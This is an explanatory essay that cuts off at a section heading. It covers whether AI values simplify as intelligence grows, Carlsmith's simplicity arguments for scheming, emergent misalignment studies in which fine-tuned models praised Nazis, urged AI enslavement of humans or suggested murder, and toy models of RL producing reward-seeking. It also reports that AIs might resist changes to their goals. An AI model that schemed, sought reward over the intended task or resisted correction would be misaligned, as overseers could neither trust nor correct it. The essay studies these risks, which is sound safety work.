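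Ngo sees a human precedent in utilitarianism. Some utilitarians think welfare consists of a long list of goods, which is hard to describe briefly. Others count only satisfied preferences, so they must treat a pointless preference like any other. Hedonists count only pleasure, and the most extreme talk of filling the universe with matter arranged to maximize happiness. Ngo found it somewhat worrying that sympathy for hedonism seems to correlate with intelligence. Readers replied that few philosophers are pure hedonists, and that the range of human intelligence is too narrow to tell us much about far more capable minds.

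Training might not prevent the drift. An AI that knows it is in training could behave well to win people's trust, whatever it wanted in the long run. Its behaviour would then depend very little on its goals, so rewards for good behaviour would not stabilise those goals, and a general pressure towards simplicity could keep changing them.

Yudkowsky, commenting on the post, thought it mattered that people would find the result worthless, and that the smallness of the pattern was unimportant. He put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny patterns at about one in four. He also had a different reason to expect small objects. If each object scores a point, the agent gets the most points by making each as small as it can. This reason has nothing to do with short descriptions, since an agent that wanted thirty kinds of object would have the same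 reason to shrink all of them.

### Even numbers and the edge of the earth

One commenter objected to the second step with the example of a simple AI that has the integers from 1 to 10 in front of it and whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When the AI becomes more intelligent and learns the concept "even", it can state its goal more briefly, but it will still accept exactly the same numbers. The commenter concluded that Ngo had shown only that descriptions of goals get shorter, not that the goals themselves get simpler.

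The AI can describe any set of acceptable numbers in ten bits, with a yes or no for each of the ten integers. Suppose it learns fifteen concepts, including "even", that each pick out a different set, and gives each a four-bit code. It uses the sixteenth code to signal that the ten yes-or-no bits follow. The goal of picking an even number now takes four bits to describe, but a goal that matches none of the concepts, such as picking 1, 4, 5 or 9, takes fourteen. Of the 1,024 possible sets, fifteen get shorter descriptions and the other 1,009 get longer ones. No code could shorten them all, because there are only 1,023 strings of fewer than ten bits.

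New concepts shorten a goal only if they capture a pattern in it. Ngo replied to the commenter with an example of a goal that new concepts fit badly. Someone who believes the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. To state that goal in modern terms, they would have to describe an imaginary world in which the known laws of physics are wrong and all the photographs from space are fakes. Ngo expects them to adapt the goal instead, perhaps to going into space, reaching the poles or pushing the frontiers of human exploration. Several old goals could turn into the same new one, so nobody could tell from the new goal which one the person had started with.

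In his other example, the goal becomes messy rather than impossible. Someone who thinks air is a basic substance has a goal about it, then learns that air is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. They now have to decide whether a mixture with slightly different proportions counts, and whether the same mixture counts at a much higher pressure. Answering every such question would make the goal very long, so they may decide to care about gases in general, until a later theory makes "gas" a messy concept too.

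The commenter accepted that different goals could merge, but expected the new goal, translated back into the old concepts, to differ only slightly from the original. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* similarly recommends that a new theory of what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value, just as astronomers who put the Sun at the centre did not expect sunrise to look any different. But this is advice about how to revise one's values, and an agent with a strong preference for short descriptions might not follow it.

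### Which goals survive

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considers an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the two models that makes their predictions about the agent's movements and observations match as closely as possible. The best translation matches the new ends with the old ends, and the new middle place with the old second and third places, with a probability of about a half for each. The agent then gives each new place the average value of the old places it corresponds to. The last column below applies the same translation to a different goal.

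| New place, from the left | Value if the agent wanted the right end | Value if it wanted the third of the four places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end stays the same, but the goal of standing in the third place becomes a strong preference for the fourth place and a weaker one for the middle, which takes longer to state than the original. Nothing in the method favours short goals. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models, but it shows that an agent can translate a goal faithfully and end up with a more complicated one.

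*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a more general result about when one agent's concepts will carry over to another's. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has concepts that fully explain how those parts are related. The first agent can be sure that its concepts are a function of the second agent's, whatever those are, if and only if the values of the first agent's concepts can also be worked out from either part alone.

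The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting this condition. Anyone can estimate it from one portion of the gas or another, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about a distant portion by studying the detailed state of a nearby one. De Blanc had used temperature as an example of a goal that new physics could endanger, because an agent taught classical physics might define it by the movement of atoms, which are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics. But if the new physics explains the gas fully and makes the same predictions about it, the agent can still work out the temperature and go on wanting it.

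The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side. Someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about which side that was.

Ngo is right about the edge of the earth, which fails the test because people who think the earth is flat make different predictions about a ship that keeps sailing in one direction. The commenter is right about the even numbers, at least while the choice is limited to the integers from 1 to 10. But if someone offers the AI a 12, the new concept changes what the AI does, because 12 is even and isn't on the original list.

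Air is somewhere in between. Outdoor air has nearly the same composition from town to town, so someone who wants fresh air on a walk probably has nothing to revise. It is less clear whether the mixture in a diver's tank counts as air.

The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so even a concept that carries over exactly may have a very long description in the new terms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to produce diamond. If its programmers define carbon by its six protons, they may have to define protons by quarks, and quarks might turn out to be made of something else. Intuitively, there should be a way to identify carbon atoms without mentioning quarks. An AI that kept its concept of a carbon atom would not need to restate its goal each time it learned deeper physics.

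### The ranger who forgets nothing

Minds keep their older concepts, and in his second post Ngo gave up the claim that intelligence compresses a mind as a whole. Someone could in theory deduce all of chemistry from the Standard Model of particle physics, but it would be far too slow. People and language models therefore store a huge number of facts they could derive from others, as the care-home assistant stored rules that followed from its principle.

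Ngo gives the example of a park ranger who knows many facts about the park's animals and then learns evolutionary theory. The ranger could now forget some of those facts and work them out again when needed, but remembering them is more useful, so the ranger ends up storing more than before. However, the facts now fit into categories such as "costly signalling" and "kin altruism", and the ranger can make better guesses about unfamiliar species that move into the park.

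Ngo calls this property systematicity and defines it loosely as the degree to which a mind stores its representations in a hierarchy, with simple ones at the top from which it could rederive the rest. He compares simple representations to a company with few employees, and systematic ones to a company with few competing power blocs. His revised claim is that intelligence makes representations more systematic. He finds this plausible but does not think anyone can yet justify it rigorously.

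The revision weakens the argument for simple values. An agent could add a general principle above its thirty values and still want each of the thirty for its own sake, just as the ranger still knows when the herons nest. Its values would be better organized, but it would now have thirty-one of them, so this would not be value systematization.

Ngo gives two reasons why goals would become systematic if beliefs did. First, there is no sharp line between goals and beliefs. Wanting Y as a means to X is much like believing that Y would be good for X, and wanting X for its own sake is much like believing that X would be good, in some vague sense of "good". Second, systematic goals are useful in the same way as systematic beliefs. An agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also look for edge cases, so it will run into gaps in its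 values more often than an agent that waits for such cases to come up.

The comparison with beliefs is weaker if there are no moral facts, because simplicity may then be no guide to values. Carlsmith notes in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that training would in that case have to carry a preference for simplicity over from beliefs to goals, much as Dai suspected people do out of habit. This could happen because a network may use the same machinery for its goals and its beliefs.

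Ngo's own favourite objection is that AIs would resist the change. In *Coalitional agency*, the third post in the series, he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with a wide range of goals will usually have reason to preserve them, because an agent that changes its goals is less likely to achieve its current ones. An AI might even accept being less intelligent to avoid such a change. This conservatism would be deliberate, and it could get stronger as the AI becomes more capable, unlike the conservatism that comes from gradient descent's small steps.

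### More to want

Another reader questioned whether more intelligent minds have simpler representations. The mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compressed understanding of calculus than most people, but he also understands much mathematics that most people can't represent at all. The same seems true of goals. A dog's goals are more complex than a paramecium's, a person's are more complex than a dog's, and Tao wants to prove theorems that the reader could not understand. If a mind shortens each of its ten goals from 30 bits to 15 but acquires 25 new 15-bit goals, their total length rises from 300 bits to 525.

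Ngo's definitions weaken this objection a little, because a mind can have thousands of goals and very few values. Proving a particular theorem, for example, might be a goal that serves a broader value such as curiosity. But a paramecium has no friendships or music to value, so at least some of the growth seems to be in values.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains Yudkowsky's view that human values have no simple core. Preferring simpler hypotheses and preferring those that match the evidence may cover most of what an ideal reasoner needs to learn about the world. Evolution selected people for finding fruit and avoiding poisonous snakes, and the resulting abilities were later good enough to discover general relativity. Yudkowsky does not expect values to generalize in the same way. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including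 knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and these do not appear to reduce to one another. A weak agent that cared only about happiness might give people more freedom, because that usually makes them a bit happier. A powerful one would more likely produce vast numbers of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom.

If this is right, human values are more like the goal of picking 1, 4, 5 or 9 than the goal of picking even numbers. Better concepts would not reveal a short description of them, so an AI that started with human values and had to shorten them would have to change them. Arbital adds that even a small change might make the result worthless. For example, an AI could know everything that makes a life go well except that someone has to be conscious to live it.

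Arbital expects human values to have no short description, partly because hardly any long strings have one, just as hardly any rankings of the 1,001 outcomes did. But human values are not a random string. Evolution and culture produced them, and such processes can generate complicated results from much shorter instructions. Past failures to reduce all values to pleasure are probably better evidence that human values have no short description.

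In the comments on Ngo's post, Yudkowsky said it would not shock him if an AI's values turned out far more complicated than human ones. He thought gradient descent might produce preferences much faster than evolution did, and that an AI might keep many of them when it reflected, though he considered the second part much less likely.

### How much does a simpler goal save?

Carlsmith estimates the saving to test an argument about scheming, in which an AI fakes good behaviour during training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training that favours simplicity could produce an AI with a very simple one. But an AI that genuinely wants to be honest and helpful needs the more complicated concepts of honesty and helpfulness.

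Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable weights of its network, and devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty. If it has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a million parameters on average, so leaving out the concept of honesty would save about a millionth of the model. But a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to predict and deceive people, so it can't leave the concept out and saves only the parameters needed to make honesty a goal.

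Pointing to a concept probably takes a tiny share of the model's parameters. Suppose the model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. It can give each one a 50-bit label, so if a parameter holds one bit, pointing to a concept of average complexity takes at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

By the same figures, an agent with thirty values needs 1,500 bits to point to them and another 203 for the 29 exchange rates between them. Replacing the thirty values with a single one would save 1,653 bits, or about one six-hundred-millionth of the model.

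Simpler concepts may not be easier to point to. They would be if a mind numbered its concepts in order of complexity and used the numbers as labels. "Pleasure" might then be number 15 and "wabi-sabi", the appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty in Japanese aesthetics, number 125,355, so their labels would take about 4 and 17 bits. But Carlsmith sees no strong reason to think that networks store concepts this way. Once a mind has learned both concepts, wanting wabi-sabi may take no more parameters than wanting pleasure. A mind with better concepts would then have less reason to simplify its values, because it could point to even complicated things with few parameters.

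Whether 50 bits matter depends on why training favours simplicity. In the explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling, a network that uses fewer parameters for one thing has more left for other things that earn reward. Fifty spare parameters out of a trillion would hardly help. But some researchers think of training as closer to a random draw, in which simpler solutions are more likely to come up. If each extra bit halved a solution's chances, a goal that took 50 more bits would be about 10<sup>15</sup> times less likely, however large the model.

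With such a strong bias, an AI trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical, and notes that most stories about scheming involve goals closer to the training, such as getting gold things for all time. Perhaps a concept becomes a goal more easily if it was prominent in training, but then the developers' intended goal would have the same advantage.

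## Language models trained on narrow bad advice

If training resembles a random draw, simple solutions come up more often because more settings of a network's weights produce them. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine settings, two return the input unchanged, two reverse its sign, and five return zero whatever the input is. With a third weight, 19 of the 27 settings return zero. Picking the weights at random would therefore usually produce the function that always returns zero, which is arguably the simplest of the three.

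*Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) analyses an extreme version of this effect. In a mathematical limit, training noise can push a larger network to the zero function even when other functions fit the data much better. Normally the training data rule out functions that fit so poorly, and the bias affects only which of the remaining functions the network learns.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe earlier evidence that the share of possible weight settings that produce a function falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer. They then test how far the number of settings explains why trained networks do well on new data. Their networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, each either +1 or −1, and learned to recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing from 30, 300 or 600 images.

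Even the smallest network has 2<sup>75,958</sup> settings, too many to check one by one. The researchers used an algorithm that moves among the settings by changing a few weights at a time, and lowers its chance of returning to combinations of training and test accuracy it has often visited. Once it visits every combination about equally often, the size of these reductions shows what share of settings produces each one. Gradient descent did better than a random choice among settings that fit the training images, but its advantage generally shrank as the number of training images grew. The study measured accuracy on new images, not description length, so it is only indirect evidence that networks are biased toward short descriptions.

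Weight decay is a separate pressure that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to penalizing the sum of the squared weights. Weights that don't help the network fit its data fade towards zero. But smaller weights don't always give a shorter description. For example, if two features always occur together and their weights must add up to 2, the network could use either one or both. Using one gives a penalty of 2² = 4, while using both equally gives 1² + 1² = 2. Weight decay therefore favours using both, even though a rule that mentions only one feature is shorter.

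Grokking was an early example of a network slowly moving from memorized answers to a general rule. Language models can generalize much faster, and sometimes much further than their developers intended.

### From insecure code to malice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice to people who had asked innocent questions.

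The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Models did not change in this way when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention behind the answers mattered as well as their content. Giving someone dangerous code without warning them seems malicious, unless they asked for it for a purpose such as teaching.

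The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model told to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, but the training data left out the instructions to be evil. GPT-4o still became misaligned, most of all when the researchers phrased their questions like the training examples.

### A character from pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and several other subjects. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

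They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, and tested the effect of strengthening each one in the original model. The feature with the largest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other effective features represented sarcasm.

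Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens a malicious character, because doing so makes such advice more likely. That character also affects the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as money, marriage and who should rule the world.

The researchers found broad misalignment even when they only rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for producing bad answers, without giving it any to copy. A reward is a single number, which conveys far less than a written answer. They inferred that misalignment in general may be "easy to specify" because the model already represents it.

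Later work supports the idea that the character comes from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of a model's internal activity before the model becomes misaligned, so fine-tuning can't have created it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four models with public weights and found that strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

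*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varies the pretraining, using small models and artificial tasks. On the hardest task, more exposure to the misaligned behaviour during pretraining made it spread further after fine-tuning. The spread, measured relative to the change on the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37.

### Why the broader change could be shorter

In the earlier estimate based on Carlsmith's figures, a model could point to any concept it already had with 50 bits. Describing a malicious character from scratch could take thousands of bits, but the model has already learned that concept, so "act like a malicious character" might take only 50. "Act like a malicious character when the subject is medicine" might take 100, because it points to two concepts. If every training example is about medicine, both fit the data equally well, and the broader one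 is shorter.

The broader change could also require adjusting the weights less. Suppose fine-tuning adjusts two numbers, *g*, which makes answers more malicious on every subject, and *m*, which does so only for medicine. Because the general character is already well developed, each unit of *g* shifts the answers by 3, while each unit of *m* shifts them by 1. To fit the training data, answers to medical questions must shift by a total of 2.

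| Change | *g* | *m* | Shift on medicine | Shift elsewhere | *g*² + *m*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Smallest possible | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

If both numbers start at zero, gradient descent reaches the second row even without weight decay, because each step changes *g* three times as much as *m*. The model ends up almost as malicious about everything else as about medicine, although none of the training examples required this.

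The numbers in this example are invented. Wang and colleagues suggest that the broad change is easy to specify, but they did not compare its length with that of a narrow one.

### Can a model learn only the narrow behaviour?

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for ways to let a model learn from narrow bad examples without becoming bad in general. This table gives their results for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice.

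| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| "Evil" direction added during training | 0.17% | 29.67% |
| Instruction to be evil during training | 9.75% | 52.47% |
| 5% random harmless examples | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.48% | 52.35% |

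The selected examples were ordinary questions with good answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probabilities than an aligned model did. Adding roughly 270 of them to the 5,400 medical examples removed more than 90% of the general misalignment but left the medical misalignment as high as before. So the model can learn something close to the narrow behaviour, at least as measured by the test questions.

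Minimum description length (MDL) offers one explanation, because it adds the bits needed to describe a change to the bits needed to correct its mistakes on the data. The broader change fits the harmless examples badly, so it would need extra bits for corrections. If the narrow change takes 50 more bits to describe, it still has the shorter total once the broad change needs an average of about a fifth of a bit more correction for each of the 270 examples.

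Two of the other defences made it harder for models to learn. With the penalty for departing from the original model, the model failed to learn arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. It scored between 0 and 1% on the three harder versions, compared with 30 to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the "evil" direction is meant to supply the malice from outside, so that training doesn't build it into the weights. In a separate test, rewarding a small model for correct mathematics raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With this defence, its accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the direction's strength.

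The selected examples interfered less, though someone has to score the candidates first. About 11% of the model's general answers were incoherent, roughly the same share as without a defence. Each result in the table comes from a single training run.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find a narrow solution without adding any examples. They trained a model on risky financial advice and varied the schedule by which the size of the training steps rose and fell. A schedule that led to a narrower solution would have produced a model that fitted the financial examples at least as well as a model trained on another schedule, but behaved better on other subjects.

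In most of the researchers' tests, the better a model fitted its narrow training data, the worse it behaved elsewhere. On 24 questions about harmful subjects, one model seemed to behave almost 16 points better out of 100 than another that fitted the data less well, but on all 320 questions the largest such difference was about 2 points. The researchers note that every training schedule may have led to the same solution, so they have not shown that a narrow solution is unavailable.

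Neither Kaczér and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared the efficiency of the broad and narrow solutions, whether in bits or in the size of the weight change. Their results fit the view that models reach the broad solution by default and need extra data to avoid it, but do not establish that models reach it because it is shorter.

### Forgetting, and the difference between a trait and a value

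Fine-tuning might instead damage the earlier training that made a model behave well. Kaczér and colleagues found that even training on secure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.08% to 1.34%. *Position* (2026) reports on models trained to express strange but harmless preferences. The misaligned share of coherent answers was 5.88% for models trained on unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.52% for those trained to like toilet humour and similar things. Kaczér and colleagues found a rate of 4.01% for insecure code, so malicious examples are apparently not necessary for an effect of that size.

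But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because misalignment also appeared in models that had little trained good behaviour to forget. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had never been trained to act as a well-behaved assistant, and it gave misaligned answers far more often after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Wang and colleagues also found strong effects in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

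It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned models have goals. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that recommends fraud to one user and praises a dictator to another may be imitating a villain without valuing harm for its own sake. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence about how a trait spreads than about values in the strict sense.

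The experiments support one step that value systematization needs, in which a learner given a narrow set of examples adopts a broad concept that accounts for them. The result isn't itself a case of systematization, because the concept would also have to account for the learner's earlier values, and an assistant's honesty and kindness don't become special cases of malice.

Training on a few good examples also seems able to restore a broad trait that bad examples have weakened. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from training on code.

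### How broad is the change?

A critic pointed out in an online discussion that the 20% rate for GPT-4o came from questions the researchers had selected. On questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 5.7%, about the same as the 5.2% for a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The critic also thought going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice was a small step, since both are advice. A researcher working on medical advice replied that their models had gone from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder her husband, which they considered a large step.

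In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 other prompts before fine-tuning it, then calculated how far each prompt was from the average training example. After fine-tuning, more distant prompts tended to produce less harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

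The format of the examples mattered as well as their meaning. Changing only the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent relationship between distance and harmfulness, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to activate the same general evil persona.

Li and colleagues also doubt that one internal direction accounts for the effect in every model. The directions they found for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the one for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, its misalignment rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tracks eight kinds of behaviour separately and concludes that emergent misalignment is a pattern of distinct changes,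 which a single rate can hide.

These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning adds one short instruction to be malicious everywhere. They are consistent with a more modest claim, that a change spreads according to similarities the model learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues' finding that they could predict the spread from the model's activity before fine-tuning supports this. Wang and colleagues had also found that different training data activated different mixtures of features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour.

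Mixing harmless examples into the training data can also make the misalignment depend on the prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good answers to ordinary questions. On the standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told the model to write its answers in a programming template, the rate was 22.3%.

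In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The misalignment had spread beyond fish recipes, but not to every topic.

Some misalignment may therefore remain undetected despite the low rates that Kaczér and colleagues achieved. A model that gives a safe answer to an ordinary question about making money might not do so if the question mentioned a hospital. "Be malicious when fish come up" also takes longer to state than "be malicious". Dubiński and colleagues expect developers' real training data to mix a few bad examples with many good ones. A model trained on such a mix may learn a longer, conditional trait instead of the short, general one.

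## Reinforcement learning over many different tasks

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often a program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code. A model could score well by learning a separate habit for each kind of task, such as checking unusual inputs when it writes code and showing each step when it does mathematics. Or it could use the same strategy on every task, working out what the grader will reward and doing that. AI researchers call this reward-seeking.

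Training a model on many different tasks might favor a motive that works on all of them over habits that each work on only one. Such a pressure towards general motives wouldn't depend on anyone exploiting the model.

Reward-seeking isn't inevitable, because a model can earn high reward without thinking about reward. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training situation. *Physics of RL*, posted online in March 2026, gives a toy model of when training would produce a reward-seeker instead. It builds on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which proposes that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. The outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with.

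### Two ways to score

The toy model divides attempts at a task into those where the AI reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *r* its average reward when it does, and *l* its average reward when it doesn't. Its overall average reward is then

*R* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

The post calls *l* the local skill because it comes from habits that may not help on other tasks. The difference *r* − *l* is the skill gap. Training raises *p* when the gap is positive and lowers it when the gap is negative.

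Training also improves both skills, but only when the AI uses them. An AI that thinks about reward once in a thousand attempts gets very little practice at it, while its local skill improves on nearly every attempt. How fast practice improves a skill depends on that skill's learnability. Either skill can eventually reach a perfect score, so the result depends on which one gets ahead early enough.

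On a single task, reward-seeking can beat local skill if it scores higher from the start and local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or if the two start with equal scores and reward-seeking improves faster.

When an AI trains on several tasks, what it learns on one can transfer to others. An AI that starts thinking about the grader when it writes code will probably do so a bit more often when it writes essays, but a habit of checking how code handles unusual inputs won't help with essays. If skill at pursuing reward transfers especially well, a large enough number of tasks will usually make reward-seeking win. If that skill transfers only about as well as the tendency to think about reward, extra tasks favour reward-seeking when reward-seeking already scores higher or improves very quickly.

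### Making up for a low starting chance

A simplified version of the model shows how variety can matter so much. Suppose an AI always earns 0.6 when it reasons about reward. Without such reasoning, its earnings start at 0.2 and rise steadily to 0.6 over 1,000 rounds of training. Suppose also that the tendency to reason about reward transfers perfectly between tasks, while skill at a particular task doesn't transfer at all.

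With a step size of 1, each round of training on a task changes the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *l*). While *p* is small, 1/*p* therefore falls by about *r* − *l* per round. This skill gap shrinks from 0.4 to zero over the 1,000 rounds and averages 0.2, so training on one task lowers 1/*p* by about 200 in total.

If the AI starts by reasoning about reward in a fraction *p* = 1/1,000 of its attempts, training on one task raises *p* only to 1/800 before its local skills catch up, so 1/*p* falls by 200. Training on six tasks could lower 1/*p* by 1,200, which is more than enough for reward-seeking to take over. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the AI to reason about reward in more than half its attempts before its local skills catch up.

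| Starting chance of reward-seeking | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 51 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 5,000 |

When the starting chance is a hundred times lower, the AI needs roughly a hundred times as many tasks. *Physics of RL* reports a similar relationship for the full model, in which reward-seeking also improves with practice. The number of tasks needed, plotted against the starting chance on logarithmic scales, forms a roughly straight line.

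The post also describes simulations in which the tasks differ. Each task is a random point in a space of 4 or 100 dimensions, and more learning transfers between points that are close together. The same pattern appeared with up to 10,000 tasks, provided that reward-seeking scored higher on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The numbers of tasks mean little because the author rescaled the distances to keep the simulations manageable.

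The author calls several of the assumptions strong and unrealistic. For example, real attempts don't divide neatly into two kinds, and transfer from different tasks may not be additive. The model also assumes that the skill an AI gains at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when it does think about reward. In practice, an AI that works out that the grader wants correct code still has to write correct code. If that skill carried over, reward-seeking would prevail more easily.

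One commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from reward-seeking's dependence on local skill, arguing that the AI may do better to improve that skill and skip the effort of thinking about graders. The toy model leaves out this effort, so it may make reward-seeking look too attractive. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers across many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Training on varied tasks can therefore make an AI more general by improving its abilities, without changing its values.

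### The same training, spread over more tasks

In the simplified example, each extra task adds 1,000 rounds, so the AI gets more training as well as more variety. Developers usually have a limited budget, which they can spend on a few tasks or many.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed and tested it on several models and RL set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward.

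The simplified example gives the same result, up to a limit. Suppose the developers can afford 10,000 rounds in total, each on one task.

| Number of tasks | Rounds on each | Average skill gap | Largest fall in 1/*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.20 until local skill catches up | 200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.38 | 3,800 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.398 | 3,980 |

Spreading the rounds over more tasks leaves less time to develop local skill on each one, while every round still strengthens the tendency to reason about reward. An AI that starts by reasoning about reward in one of every 1,000 attempts becomes a reward-seeker with ten tasks but not with one. If it starts at one in 3,000, ten tasks are too few but a hundred are enough. If it starts at one in 5,000, no number of tasks is enough, because 1/*p* can't fall by more than 4,000 in 10,000 rounds.

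Another way to measure these pressures comes from evolutionary biology. In its standard form, the Price equation divides the change in the average level of a trait into two parts:

Change in average *s* = Cov(*w*, *s*) + E(*w* × Δ*s*)

For a language model, *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *w* is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. The first term, selection, is the covariance between the two, which is positive when training makes answers that show the trait more likely. The second term, transmission, is the average change in the trait within answers that are otherwise the same. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain reasoning about the grader, and one update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The selection term is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so their share rises to 15%. The transmission term is zero, because the update doesn't change whether a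 given answer contains such reasoning.

Transmission can matter when the trait is something inside the network, since the same answer may produce different internal activity after an update. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked internal features while a model learned to solve school mathematics problems. One version held the features for each answer fixed, so only selection could change their average. Over 20 training steps, whether a feature rose or fell was associated with its initial correlation with reward, though the size and path of the change varied between features. The Price equation accounted for the changes accurately.

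Reinforcement learning can select for a trait that doesn't itself cause high reward. If a model's best answers on coding tasks happen to be cheerful, training on those tasks will make it more cheerful. If its best answers on legal tasks are solemn, training on both may leave its average cheerfulness unchanged, though a model that can tell the tasks apart might learn to be cheerful about code and solemn about law. Varied training can cancel accidental associations, but it won't cancel a motive that helps on every task.

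### What o3 believed about its grader

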